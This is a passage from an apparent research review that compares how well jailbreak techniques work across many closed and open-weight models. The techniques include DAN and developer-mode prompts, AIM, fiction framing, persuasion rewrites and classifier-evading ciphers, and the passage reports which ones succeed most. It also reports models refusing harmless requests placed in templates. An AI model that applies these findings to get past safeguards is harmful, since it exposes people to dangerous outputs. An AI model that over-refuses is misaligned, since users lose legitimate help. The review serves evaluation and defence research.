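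A prompt that works on one vendor's model may be useless on another's. In one of HarmBench's tests, software wrote attack prompts by trying them on GPT-4, and the researchers then sent the finished prompts to the other models. On standard requests, these prompts succeeded 66.8% of the time on the June snapshot of GPT-4, 81.9% on GPT-4 Turbo, 32.7% on Gemini Pro and 0% on all three Claude models. Forum prompts have a similar problem because their writers mostly aimed them at ChatGPT. Wei and colleagues changed the names in their templates before testing Claude, but Mazeika and colleagues describe only inserting the requests, so some of their templates may still have addressed ChatGPT.

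The comparison is also weaker because Anthropic's and Google's APIs applied filters that the researchers could not switch off, while OpenAI's had none as far as they knew. A refusal from Claude may therefore have come from the model or from a filter. HarmBench shows that Anthropic's service was harder to jailbreak than OpenAI's in early 2024, but not how much of the difference came from model training.

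### GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

HarmBench stops at Claude 2.1, and the more recent comparisons start with Claude Sonnet 4. In February 2026, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 3,312 prompts for *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*. They report an overall attack success rate of 22.6%, which seems high for recent models. But this is not a success rate for mode-switch prompts, because none of their 13 techniques assigns the model a persona or claims that it is in another mode, although they mention DAN as a known type of jailbreak.

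The researchers selected 81 harmful requests from four public collections, including AdvBench and HarmBench. They sent each request unchanged and then rewritten with the techniques, but used only the simplest techniques for three copyright requests. Each model received 1,104 prompts, one message at a time. A language model sorted the responses into four levels, from full refusal to full answer, and the binary success rate counts only full answers.

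The table groups the techniques by kind. The number of prompts in each group follows from the study's design.

| Kind of prompt | Prompts per model | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 81 | 2% | 2% | 11% |
| Disguised wording | 243 | 3% | 3% | 12% |
| Respectable purpose or fiction | 312 | 7% | 3% | 33% |
| Unusual answer format | 234 | 61% | 24% | 34% |
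| Question about detection, evidence or history | 234 | 47% | 39% | 33% |
| All prompts | 1,104 | 25.8% | 15.0% | 26.9% |

About three-quarters of all the successes came from the last two kinds of technique. GPT-5 and Gemini have nearly the same overall success rate, but without those techniques the rate is about 5% for GPT-5, 3% for Claude and 22% for Gemini. Gemini gave full answers much more often than GPT-5 to plain requests and to requests with a respectable purpose. GPT-5 refused only 26.2% of all its prompts outright, however, and when a request had a respectable purpose, most of its responses contained much of the requested information without being full answers.

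High rates for the last two kinds of technique may also partly reflect answers that no vendor had trained its model to refuse. Many of these prompts ask how to detect or investigate a crime, and a thorough answer can help the police as well as a criminal. The judge saw the category of harm but not the original request, so it could not check whether the response answered that request.

The judge was Claude Sonnet 4, one of the three models tested. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju compared its verdicts with their own on 100 responses and found 91% agreement. That is reasonable accuracy overall, but it doesn't show whether Claude judged its own responses more leniently than the others. Jailbreaks succeeded least often against Claude, so this is worth testing with a judge from another company.

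Fiction framing, which presents the request as research for a story, is the technique closest to a persona prompt. It changes the purpose of the answer but, unlike DAN, leaves the model in its normal role. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju report results for individual techniques only as weighted scores, in which a partial leak counts as one-third, a response with most of the requested information as two-thirds and a full answer as one. Fiction framing scored 54% on GPT-5, 35% on Claude and 83% on Gemini, compared with 7%, 7% and 21% for plain requests.

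Like the StrongREJECT scores, these are not success rates. The binary figures better indicate how often fiction framing got a full answer from Claude. The four techniques in its group got full answers to about 3% of 312 prompts, or about nine. Even if fiction framing accounted for all nine, it would have succeeded on only about 12% of its 78 requests. The same calculation gives a maximum of about 28% for GPT-5 and no useful limit for Gemini.

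Two of the three disguises changed only the spelling or arrangement of the text, and both did slightly worse than plain requests on all three models. On Claude, one of them lowered the weighted score from 7.4% to 4.5%. The researchers read some of the responses and found that the models recognised the attempts. OpenAI's November 2023 snapshots had responded similarly to well-known templates.

### Cisco's tests of 15 closed models

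*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) reports tests of 15 closed models from five vendors. Conley and Chang work at Cisco, which sells AI security tools and so has a commercial interest in the risks that such tests reveal. They sent each model 2,006 single messages and also ran multi-turn conversations in which the attacker could adapt to the model's responses. In the conversations they counted each attack separately, for a total of 6,986, or nearly five per conversation.

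Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts and filters that a finished product may have. The table shows the single-message attack success rates that they state or that can be derived from their figures.

| Model | Single message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
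| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Jailbreak success rates for the five Claude models ranged from 2.19% to 3.64% on single messages and from 11.16% to 16.20% over several turns. GPT-5.4's single-message rate falls within the Claude range, so the large gap that Wei and colleagues found between the two companies' models in 2023 does not appear in this test. Over several turns, GPT-5.4 had a higher rate than every Claude model, but the rates for its smaller versions, Mini (12.18%) and Nano (12.61%), were within the Claude range. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok were clearly easier to jailbreak in both tests.

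The Claude results also don't show a steady decline. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 11.16% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 16.20% against Opus 4.6, while the rates for Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 were similar, at 12.97% and 13.36%. With an average of 466 attacks per model, the difference between the Opus models would be slightly larger than chance normally produces if the attacks were independent. But several attacks came from the same conversation, so the increase may not be real. The tests used a mixture of techniques, so they don't show whether mode-switch prompts in particular worked better or worse on the newer models.

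Conley and Chang found that multi-turn attacks that used role play or persuaded the model to adopt a persona succeeded 29.89% of the time across all 15 models, the highest rate among the five strategies they compared. The lowest was 20.04%, for gradual escalation. The 15 models' average multi-turn success rate was 27.5%, so role play was only slightly more effective than multi-turn attacks overall.

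That average depends heavily on which models were in the test. For each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models differed by 79.51 to 89.25 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok without reasoning had by far the highest rates overall, and the other 13 models averaged about 19%. The 29.89% for role play is therefore a poor estimate for Claude or GPT-5.4. It also doesn't apply to someone who pastes in one developer-mode template, because the attackers in this test could change their approach after a refusal.

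Conley and Chang report their highest single-message success rate, 37.50%, for a procedure called "Imposter AI". They do not define the procedure, so the figure cannot count as evidence about mode-switch prompts, although the name could suggest a false claim about the model's identity or mode.

The authors chose prompts partly for their high success rates, and warn that the results don't show how often jailbreaks succeed in ordinary use. They also took the success labels from an existing dataset without rechecking them, and don't explain how people and software divided the labelling. The differences between models are more useful than the absolute rates, since every model faced the same kind of test. Differences between single-message and multi-turn results are harder to interpret, because the two tests used different prompts and counted different units. Nova 2 Lite, for example, did worse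 than most models on single messages and best of all over several turns.

A single setting can affect the jailbreak success rate as much as the choice of vendor. Conley and Chang tested Grok 4.1 Fast under the same conditions with and without reasoning, which lets the model work through a problem before answering. Turning reasoning on cut the success rate over several turns from 88.30% to 43.47%. A rate for "Grok 4.1 Fast" could therefore be wrong by a factor of two if it doesn't specify the reasoning setting, just as a rate for "GPT-4" can mislead without a snapshot date.

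### Anthropic's tests of its classifiers

Anthropic also uses separate models, called Constitutional Classifiers, to block dangerous messages and answers. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, these classifiers protected Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The researchers applied their 28 jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology requests, collected the models' responses and ran the latest classifier on each exchange. They report the evasion rate, the share of exchanges that the classifier did not block.

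An evasion rate sets an upper limit on the attack success rate against the whole system, because a jailbreak succeeds only if the model answers and the classifier misses the answer. The success rate can be lower, because the model may refuse a request that the classifier lets through.

Most of the jailbreaks had evasion rates near zero. Zhu and colleagues describe three exceptions: an automated attack that evaded the classifier on 92% to 100% of requests, a prompt injection that reached 84% on two of the three models, and some complex ciphers that reached 52% to 92%. They name no role-play jailbreak among the exceptions, so the role-play prompts in their set presumably had rates near zero too.

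Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had been trying to defeat Anthropic's safeguards, not from prompt-sharing sites. Old forum templates would probably do no better against the classifier than the role-play prompts in this set. But with 25 requests, even a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 13%.

The classifier test also covers only biology, so it doesn't measure how often a mode-switch prompt would get Claude to help with fraud or hate speech, where the outcome may depend on the model's own training.

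## What newer models refuse: the request or the known wording

The success rates of old jailbreak templates could have fallen for two reasons. One is template recognition, where the vendor's system has learned to spot familiar kinds of prompt and refuses them whatever they contain. The other is general refusal, where the model has become better at refusing harmful requests whatever text surrounds them. Template recognition alone gives little protection against a new kind of prompt, while a model with general refusal should refuse a harmful request inside a new developer-mode prompt as reliably as inside an old one.

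The attack success rate of a known template can't separate these explanations, because both predict that it falls. Other tests can.

| Test | Template recognition predicts | General refusal predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful question in a known template | Refusal | Refusal |
| Harmful question with no template | No change from earlier snapshots | More refusals, unless the model already refused nearly everything |
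| Harmless question in a known template | Refusal | An answer |
| Harmful question in unfamiliar wording | Often an answer | Refusal |

### The constant baseline

In tests by Shen and colleagues, all three 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 answered about 41% of harmful requests asked without a jailbreak template, although most of the well-known jailbreak templates failed on the last snapshot. If OpenAI had made the model better at refusing harmful requests in general, that rate should have fallen.

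One weakness of this argument is that most of the plain questions GPT-3.5 answered came from seven permissive categories, such as legal advice and political lobbying. The six categories it mostly refused contributed only 0.04 of the 0.41 baseline. Even if OpenAI had trained the model to refuse every question in those six, the baseline would have fallen only to about 0.37, and a partial improvement would hardly have shown.

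On HarmBench, whose requests are harder, GPT-3.5's November snapshot answered far fewer of the standard requests inside jailbreak templates than the June snapshot did, but about twice as many without a template. If the newer snapshot had become more likely to refuse the requests themselves, it should also have answered fewer of the plain ones.

In Shen and colleagues' tests, the November snapshot also answered only about a quarter as many questions inside a template as without one, so it was responding to more than the question. It may have been refusing what some templates demand, such as playing an immoral character or swearing constantly, but those demands are still part of the wording around the question.

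Template recognition can't depend only on a list of famous prompts, because the little-known prompts that Shen and colleagues tested also lost most of their success on the November snapshot. Whatever OpenAI added probably responds to features that many jailbreak prompts share.

GPT-4, by contrast, refused a larger share of sensitive questions in June 2023 than in March, both with and without the AIM template. This is what we would expect if it had learned to refuse the requests themselves and not just the template's wording, although its weaker instruction following could explain part of the drop in answers with AIM.

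### Harmless questions inside a template

Shen and colleagues took the templates that no longer worked on the November snapshot and inserted harmless questions, such as the result of 1 + 1. GPT-3.5 still refused, which shows that a template alone could trigger a refusal. The researchers don't report how many templates or questions they tried, so the test doesn't show how often this happened.

Claude v1.3 also refused a harmless control question inside the AIM and Evil Confidant templates, though not inside the two developer-mode templates. The other results from Wei and colleagues look more like refusal of the harmful request itself. Twelve of their methods, including some deliberately weakened variants, never got a harmful answer from Claude, but nine of those 12 still got an answer to the harmless question. GPT-4 refused all 32 harmful requests inside the Evil Confidant template but answered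 the control question there. Each of these results rests on a single harmless question.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, ran the test on a larger scale with four open-weight models of seven or eight billion parameters. Their template is not a mode-switch prompt. It announces that the request is in an unusual encoding and asks the model to work with it. In one condition they left the request in ordinary text, so that the template was the only unusual thing about the message. They sent 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching subjects, and measured how far refusal depended on harm:

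harm gap = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests

The gap is 1 for a model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless one, and 0 for a model that refuses both kinds at the same rate, however high that rate is.

| Model | Harmful refused, plain | Harmful refused, in template | Harmless refused, plain | Harmless refused, in template | Harm gap, plain | Harm gap, in template |
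|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

Inside the template, Llama refused 83 of the 100 harmless requests, up from 10 without it, while Qwen refused 12, up from 11. The template cut the gap between Llama's refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests by 67 percentage points (95% interval 56 to 78). Qwen's gap fell by 2 points, which could easily be chance. Llama's results therefore fit refusal of the known wording, and Qwen's fit refusal of the request itself, though the two models are about the same size. A test that used only harmful requests would barely show this difference and would make Llama look slightly safer, because inside the template it refused 99% of them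 and Qwen refused 92%.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the 2023 study of GPT-4 and Claude included a harmless control with every attack, and write that no later paper did the same. HarmBench, for example, contains only harmful requests. Its near-zero success rates for templates on Claude 2 could therefore mean that the model refuses the requests or that it refuses the known wording of the templates.

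### Familiar and unfamiliar wording

If newer models refuse the request itself, a freshly written prompt should do no better than an old template. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested both kinds of prompt on three of Anthropic's 2026 models, using 7,826 harmful requests. Franco put each request through six fixed treatments, including a DAN-style role play and several ways of disguising the text. An open-weight model without refusal training also rewrote each request once using persuasion strategies, without seeing the target's response. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different vendor, rated the response harmful.

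| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six fixed treatments | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| Newly written persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |

The fixed treatments succeeded 80 times in 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 17 times on Fable 5. Even if all of these successes came from the role play, its success rate would be only about 1.0% on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5. This is the best available evidence on how well old persona prompts work against Anthropic's recent models, but the study doesn't include a developer-mode prompt.

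The comparison gives some support to both explanations. Newly written prompts succeeded about 18 times as often as the fixed treatments on Opus 4.8 and about 12 times as often on Fable 5, which suggests that the models refuse partly because they recognize known wording. But Fable 5 still resisted more than 99.5% of the newly written prompts, so template recognition can't fully explain its refusals. The persuasion strategies include appeals to authority, which resemble a claim to special access, but Franco doesn't report their results separately.

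Persuasion succeeded 18 times as often on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, as on Fable 5. Franco used a newer model to write the prompts for the Fable 5.1 test, so some of the increase may reflect a better attacker. Still, one version's resistance to unfamiliar wording does not guarantee that the next version will resist it.

Other tests show a much larger effect of wording. Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, found that 31 frontier models failed 3.84% of standard harmful prompts but 55.75% overall after stylistic rewriting. In *Intent Laundering* (2026), the average attack success rate across ten models rose from 3.86% on the original AdvBench requests to 87.54% on versions that kept the intent but lacked the usual signs of it. None of these rewrites was a mode claim, so the results don't show that a new developer-mode prompt would succeed.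 They do suggest that models recognise the familiar phrasing of harmful requests as well as familiar templates. If so, a low success rate on a well-known benchmark is weak evidence that a model refuses harmful requests in general.

Shen and colleagues found similar evidence for the templates. Rewording the failed prompts restored part of their success on the November snapshot of GPT-3.5.

Researchers have begun to train models to refuse harmful requests however they are worded. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a jailbreak as a harmful request in a wrapper and trains the model to give the same refusal it would give to the bare request. The training and test sets contain 100 different requests each, but use the same kind of jailbreak. A good score would therefore show that refusal carries over to new requests, but not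 that it carries over to new framings. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) uses a harder test with a separate collection of jailbreak attempts. It also checks whether the model starts refusing harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks.

The cleanest test withholds whole families of prompts from training. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) trains models to refuse plainly worded illegal instructions, then tests them with four kinds of attack absent from the training data, including in-the-wild templates. Outsiders can't do this with GPT or Claude models because they don't know which templates the vendors used in training.

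### Trained refusals and filters

Even when a known template clearly triggers a refusal, users can't tell whether the model or a separate filter recognised it, because they see only the refusal. OpenAI could have caused the November pattern in GPT-3.5 by training the model to refuse jailbreak templates, or by adding a filter for incoming messages without changing the model.

The refused sum does rule out a filter that checks only answers, which would have found nothing wrong with "2".

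Missing replies are even harder to interpret, because through an API, a model that stops without answering looks the same as a filter that blocks the exchange. In two of Franco's attack families, Fable 5 returned no text in 43.9% of attempts, compared with 9.0% for Opus 4.8. One of the two families is an automated attack that keeps rewriting the request based on the target's responses. It succeeded in 8.5% of all attempts on Opus 4.8 and 5.0% on Fable 5. Among the attempts that got a reply, the rates were 10.1% and 9.7%, so most of Fable 5's advantage against this attack came from missing replies. Its advantage against one-shot persuasion remained, with a success rate of 0.7% on Fable 5 and 3.1% on Opus 4.8.

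Developers can add a safeguard without telling the user. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes a service that automatically inserts a system message into each exchange. The model with this message scored 67.0 out of 100 for safety on a set of adversarial prompts, compared with 58.4 for the base model, though further training may explain part of the gap. Someone testing the service from outside would measure the model and the message together.

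Open-weight models remove this ambiguity because researchers can run them without a vendor's filters. Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of harmless requests inside the encoding template therefore came from the model. Since training alone can make refusal depend on a template, a closed model's refusal of a harmless question in a template doesn't prove that a filter blocked it.

### What refused harmless questions cost

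Blocking a famous template has little effect on honest users. Somebody who wants the result of 1 + 1 has no reason to use a DAN prompt and can ask again without it. Honest users are affected more when the system responds to features that jailbreak prompts share with ordinary messages. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) notes that superficial cues, such as safety-related keywords, often trigger refusals of harmless requests. Role play and instructions to adopt a character are also common in fiction, games and language practice.

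*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a model with eight billion parameters on harmless requests that look like jailbreaks because they use role-play openings, hypothetical framings or persona instructions. The model gave four responses to each request and refused in 17.5% of all responses. If refusals had occurred at random, almost every request would have been answered at least once, but 9% never were. Those requests account for about half of all the refusals, so asking again would often not have helped.

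Further training can reduce unnecessary refusals. Zhang and colleagues tested successive training stages of Tülu 3, whose developers had added harmless requests to the training data for this purpose. Between the first and last stages, the refusal rate fell from 45% to 16% on plain harmless requests, but only from 100% to 96% on harmful ones. Refusals of harmless requests written in disguised characters also fell, from 79% to 48%, but the finished model still refused these three times as often as harmless requests in plain text.

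## Small and open-weight models

Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a model's size is the number of parameters it has, so a "7B" model has seven billion. Models with fewer than about ten billion can run on an ordinary computer, outside any vendor's service, and people often claim that old mode-switch prompts still work on them.

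In tests, many small models answer harmful questions placed inside an old jailbreak template, but a lot of them also answer the same questions without one. Others, such as Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1, refuse almost everything sent in a well-known template.

### Subtracting the baseline

Shen and colleagues ran their 55 well-known prompts on six models. Besides GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they tested Google's closed model PaLM 2 and three open-weight models from spring 2023: ChatGLM from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, Dolly from Databricks, and Vicuna from the research group LMSYS. On Dolly the prompts succeeded 87.0% of the time on average, against 68.5% on GPT-3.5, which makes Dolly look like the easiest model to jailbreak. But Dolly answered 85.7% of the same questions with no prompt at all. Subtracting the baseline shows how much the prompts contributed:

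gain = average rate with prompts − baseline rate

The last two columns of the table give the averages for the six categories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mostly refused, such as fraud and malware.

| Model | Parameters | Baseline | With prompts | Gain | Baseline, six categories | With prompts, six categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | closed | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.275 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 | closed | 0.442 | 0.685 | 0.243 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
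| Vicuna | 7B | 0.477 | 0.656 | 0.179 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| ChatGLM | 6.2B | 0.597 | 0.681 | 0.084 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| PaLM 2 | closed | 0.528 | 0.555 | 0.027 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Dolly | 6.9B | 0.857 | 0.870 | 0.013 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The jailbreak prompts helped least on Dolly, the model with the highest success rate. Databricks did not use reinforcement learning from human feedback to train it, and it rarely refused even without a jailbreak prompt. In the six categories, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and ChatGLM all reached success rates between 55% and 60% with the prompts. Without them, the rates ranged from 9% for GPT-3.5 to 37% for ChatGLM.

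Simple subtraction somewhat understates the prompts' effect on Dolly, which already answered 85.7% of the questions at baseline and so could gain at most 14.3 points. Dividing each model's gain by the share of questions it refused at baseline corrects for this and gives 47% for GPT-3.5, 34% for Vicuna, 21% for ChatGLM and 9% for Dolly, so the prompts still helped less on the open-weight models. The ChatGLM figures deserve some caution, because ChatGLM also judged the responses.

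The best developer-mode prompts were also less effective on small open-weight models. The most effective one succeeded about 99% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the highest rates on the smaller models were 89.7% on Dolly, 88.4% on ChatGLM and 86.4% on Vicuna. Small models in 2023 may not have been able to follow such long prompts reliably.

### Developer-mode prompts on five small models

Chu and colleagues tested Dev Mode v2, Dev Mode with Rant and AIM on five open-weight models with six to eight billion parameters, using the same 160 questions as for GPT-4. They also tested DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, but treated it like a closed model because they lacked the computing power to run it themselves.

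| Prompt | Vicuna 7B | ChatGLM3 6B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-V3 671B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak prompt | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Dev Mode v2 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Dev Mode with Rant | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| AIM | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The five small models are close in size, but the success rate of Dev Mode v2 ranges from 0% to 89%. On Vicuna, both developer-mode prompts succeeded on at least 77% of the questions that the model doesn't answer without them. This minimum assumes that the prompts also got answers to every question Vicuna answers anyway. On ChatGLM3, the minimum is 44% for Dev Mode v2 and 66% for the longer prompt.

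All three Llama models answered fewer questions with any of the templates than without one. Llama 3.1 answered about 62 of the 160 plain questions and none in 480 attempts with a template. Chu and colleagues think that such models recognise well-known jailbreak prompts and refuse them whatever the question. Llama-3.1-8B also refused most harmless requests inside Zhang and colleagues' encoding template. So these three templates no longer work on Llama 3.1, but it may still answer the same questions in a prompt it has not learned to recognise. The strongest attack in the comparison, which combines a long template with an automatic search for a suffix, succeeded on 55% of the questions.

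DeepSeek-V3 was the newest model in the test and about a hundred times the size of the others. The AIM persona prompt got it to answer every question. Claiming developer mode with Dev Mode v2 made little difference overall, adding only three percentage points to the baseline, or about five questions. The template may still have gained answers to some difficult questions while losing answers to some easy ones.

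Chu and colleagues note that the three most vulnerable models, Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, were either made by OpenAI or trained on ChatGPT's output. Most jailbreak prompts were written for ChatGPT, so models trained on its output may share its weaknesses. That would explain AIM's success on DeepSeek-V3, but ChatGLM3 was almost as vulnerable to AIM as Vicuna, so a link to ChatGPT can't be the only reason AIM works.

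### Model families in HarmBench

Mazeika and colleagues included 24 open-source models in HarmBench, several in two or three sizes. The table shows how often six model families answered the 200 standard requests, first without a template and then with the requests placed inside the in-the-wild templates. Each cell lists the rates in the same order as the sizes.

| Family | Parameters | Plain request | With templates |
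|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 7B, 13B, 70B | 0.0%, 0.5%, 0.0% | 0.1%, 0.6%, 0.0% |
| Qwen Chat | 7B, 14B, 72B | 7.0%, 9.5%, 8.5% | 28.4%, 31.5%, 42.2% |
| Baichuan 2 | 7B, 13B | 14.0%, 12.5% | 31.2%, 36.7% |
| Vicuna | 7B, 13B | 21.5%, 13.5% | 47.5%, 46.9% |
| Orca 2 | 7B, 13B | 41.0%, 44.0% | 51.9%, 54.1% |
| Koala | 7B, 13B | 49.5%, 29.5% | 31.6%, 39.8% |

Llama 2 refused nearly everything with or without a template. SOLAR, a 10.7-billion-parameter model, answered 74.0% of plain requests and 75.3% of those in templates, so the templates made no real difference. Templates mattered most for models with some safety training but not enough. They raised the success rate from 7.0% to 28.4% on Qwen 7B and from 46.0% to 71.1% on Mistral 7B.

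On the smaller Koala model, the templates lowered the success rate from 49.5% to 31.6%. HarmBench counts any clear attempt to do what was asked as a success, however poor the answer, so the templates either triggered refusals or distracted the model from the request.

These rates are not specific to mode-switch prompts. HarmBench draws five templates at random for each request from a pool of 114, according to *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025), which used the same procedure. Neither study reports separate results for mode-switch templates.

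### Models below five billion parameters

Wang and colleagues tested 59 models released between April 2023 and April 2025. The models had 135 million to five billion parameters, small enough for phones and other devices. The researchers asked each model 70 harmful questions, five in each of 14 categories. They asked the questions plainly and with 11 attack methods, one of which used the in-the-wild templates, and judged the responses with HarmBench's classifier.

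Of the 59 models, 22 answered more than half of the plain questions without a jailbreak. The old templates made at least 18 of these 22 less likely to answer. The success rate fell from 71.4% to 59.7% for the final version of TinyLlama, and from 75.7% to 39.7% for a small version of Dolly.

The most extreme case is MobiLlama, a family of very small models from a university in Abu Dhabi. The half-billion-parameter version answered 52.9% of plain questions but only 2.3% of those inside a template. Wang and colleagues suggest that it could not handle long inputs. They found that the model families that best resisted complicated attacks also gave the responses least relevant to the questions. MobiLlama's low rate with templates is therefore probably due to a failure to process the prompts, although the success rate alone would make the model look well protected.

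The templates raised success rates more often on models that refused most plain questions. Of the 37 models that answered no more than half, about 22 had a higher success rate with the templates. The gains were usually modest. The rate for Qwen2.5-3B rose from 14.3% to 31.1%, and the rate for a four-billion-parameter MiniCPM model rose from 15.7% to 36.0%. Across all 59 models, no set of in-the-wild templates came close to the 99% that the best developer-mode prompts had reached on GPT-3.5. These figures are averages over many templates, so one strong prompt could have done much better.

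A jailbreak counted as successful on a very small model may also be useless to an attacker. Wang and colleagues measured how often the successful responses repeated the same sequences of words. The repetition rate was about 0.8 for Dolly and above 0.4 for most of the other weakly protected families, compared with less than 0.05 for two larger models of 12 and 14 billion parameters. One TinyLlama version mostly repeated generic phrases when asked for harmful guidance. Souly and colleagues described empty jailbreaks of this kind.

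### A pilot test of DAN prompts

Failure First, a research programme that publishes on its own website, has tested old jailbreak prompts on newer models under the name "Jailbreak Archaeology". The undated report describes 64 scenarios based on techniques from 2022 to 2025. The pilot tested five DAN-style prompts on each of two small open-weight models. Llama 3.2, with 3.2 billion parameters, answered none, and a DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion answered three.

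A sample of five is far too small to estimate a success rate. The 95% interval is roughly 0 to 43% for Llama and 23% to 88% for DeepSeek, and if the two models were equally vulnerable, chance would produce a split this uneven about one time in six. Other language models labeled the responses, Claude for one model and Gemini for the other, although the report also calls this human validation. At least one of the three DeepSeek responses labeled successful was vague and largely inaccurate.

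Wang and colleagues tested what appear to be the same two models with more questions and a broader set of templates. DeepSeek-R1 answered 28.9% of 350 attempts and Llama 3.2 answered 16.9%. Both rates are compatible with the pilot's intervals, but the models differ by 12 percentage points, compared with 60 in the pilot. Both models also gave some harmful answers without the templates, each answering 27.1% of plain questions.

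Failure First also ran all 64 scenarios on GPT-5.2, through OpenAI's coding tool, and counted no full or partial answers. Seventeen of the scenarios were DAN prompts, too few to rule out a true success rate of up to 18% for such prompts. A keyword rule would have put the overall success rate on GPT-5.2 at 75%, because the model explained its refusals at length. The success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also near zero, but a filter blocked 18 of the 64 messages before they reached the model.

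*Evaluating the Universality of 'Do Anything Now' Jailbreak Prompts* (Nabavirazavi, Zad and Iyengar, 2025) found that basic jailbreak prompts succeeded more than half the time on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and o1, a model that reasons before it answers. All three are OpenAI models, so the results don't show that DAN prompts work universally. An overall rate above 50% also doesn't show how much the prompts contributed. The evidence from open-weight models points against universality, since AIM got answers to all of Chu and colleagues' questions from DeepSeek-V3 and to none from Llama 3.1.

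### Does size matter?

Small size does not seem to make models more vulnerable. Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between size and resistance within six model families, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Consistent with this, success rates for in-the-wild templates rose with size in Qwen, Baichuan 2, Orca 2 and Koala, and stayed about the same in Llama 2 and Vicuna. Only the rise for Qwen, from 28.4% to 42.2%, is clearly larger than chance would produce with 200 requests.

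Wang and colleagues measured how model size relates to jailbreak success among the smaller models, using Spearman's correlation, which compares how two quantities rank the models and runs from −1 to 1. The correlation between size and the average success rate, including plain questions, was 0.11, which could easily be chance. But for two attacks that start from hand-written jailbreak templates, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.50. The larger models in this group were thus somewhat easier to jailbreak with elaborate prompts, the opposite of what the claim about size predicts.

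The four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, which Wang and colleagues all tested with the same questions, suggest why.

| Qwen3 model | Plain questions | With in-the-wild templates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 35.7% | 17.4% |
| 1.7B | 24.3% | 36.0% |
| 4B | 22.9% | 26.6% |
| 14B | 20.0% | 21.1% |

The larger the model, the less often it answered plain questions. The templates worked least well on the smallest model (17.4%) and best on the second smallest (36.0%). One explanation is that a model must be capable enough to follow a long template before the template can mislead it, and that the two larger Qwen3 models were better at refusing, which offset their greater capability. With 70 questions per model, only the increase from the smallest to the second smallest is clearly more than chance, so the decline at the larger sizes may not be real.

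Results for two versions of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, both with 3.8 billion parameters, also suggest that the ability to process long text matters. The templates succeeded 15.7% of the time on the version with a context window of about 4,000 tokens and 29.1% of the time on the version with a 128,000-token window. Hardly any jailbreak template is long enough to fill the smaller window, so the templates probably worked more often on the second version because it was better at using long prompts.

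Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025) came to a somewhat different conclusion in *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency*. They tested 13 models with fewer than four billion parameters and three with seven or eight billion, and found a slight link between size and safety on plain harmful questions and a stronger one under jailbreak attacks. None of their attacks was a mode-switch prompt. The closest was DeepInception, a fixed template that places the question inside nested fictional scenes.

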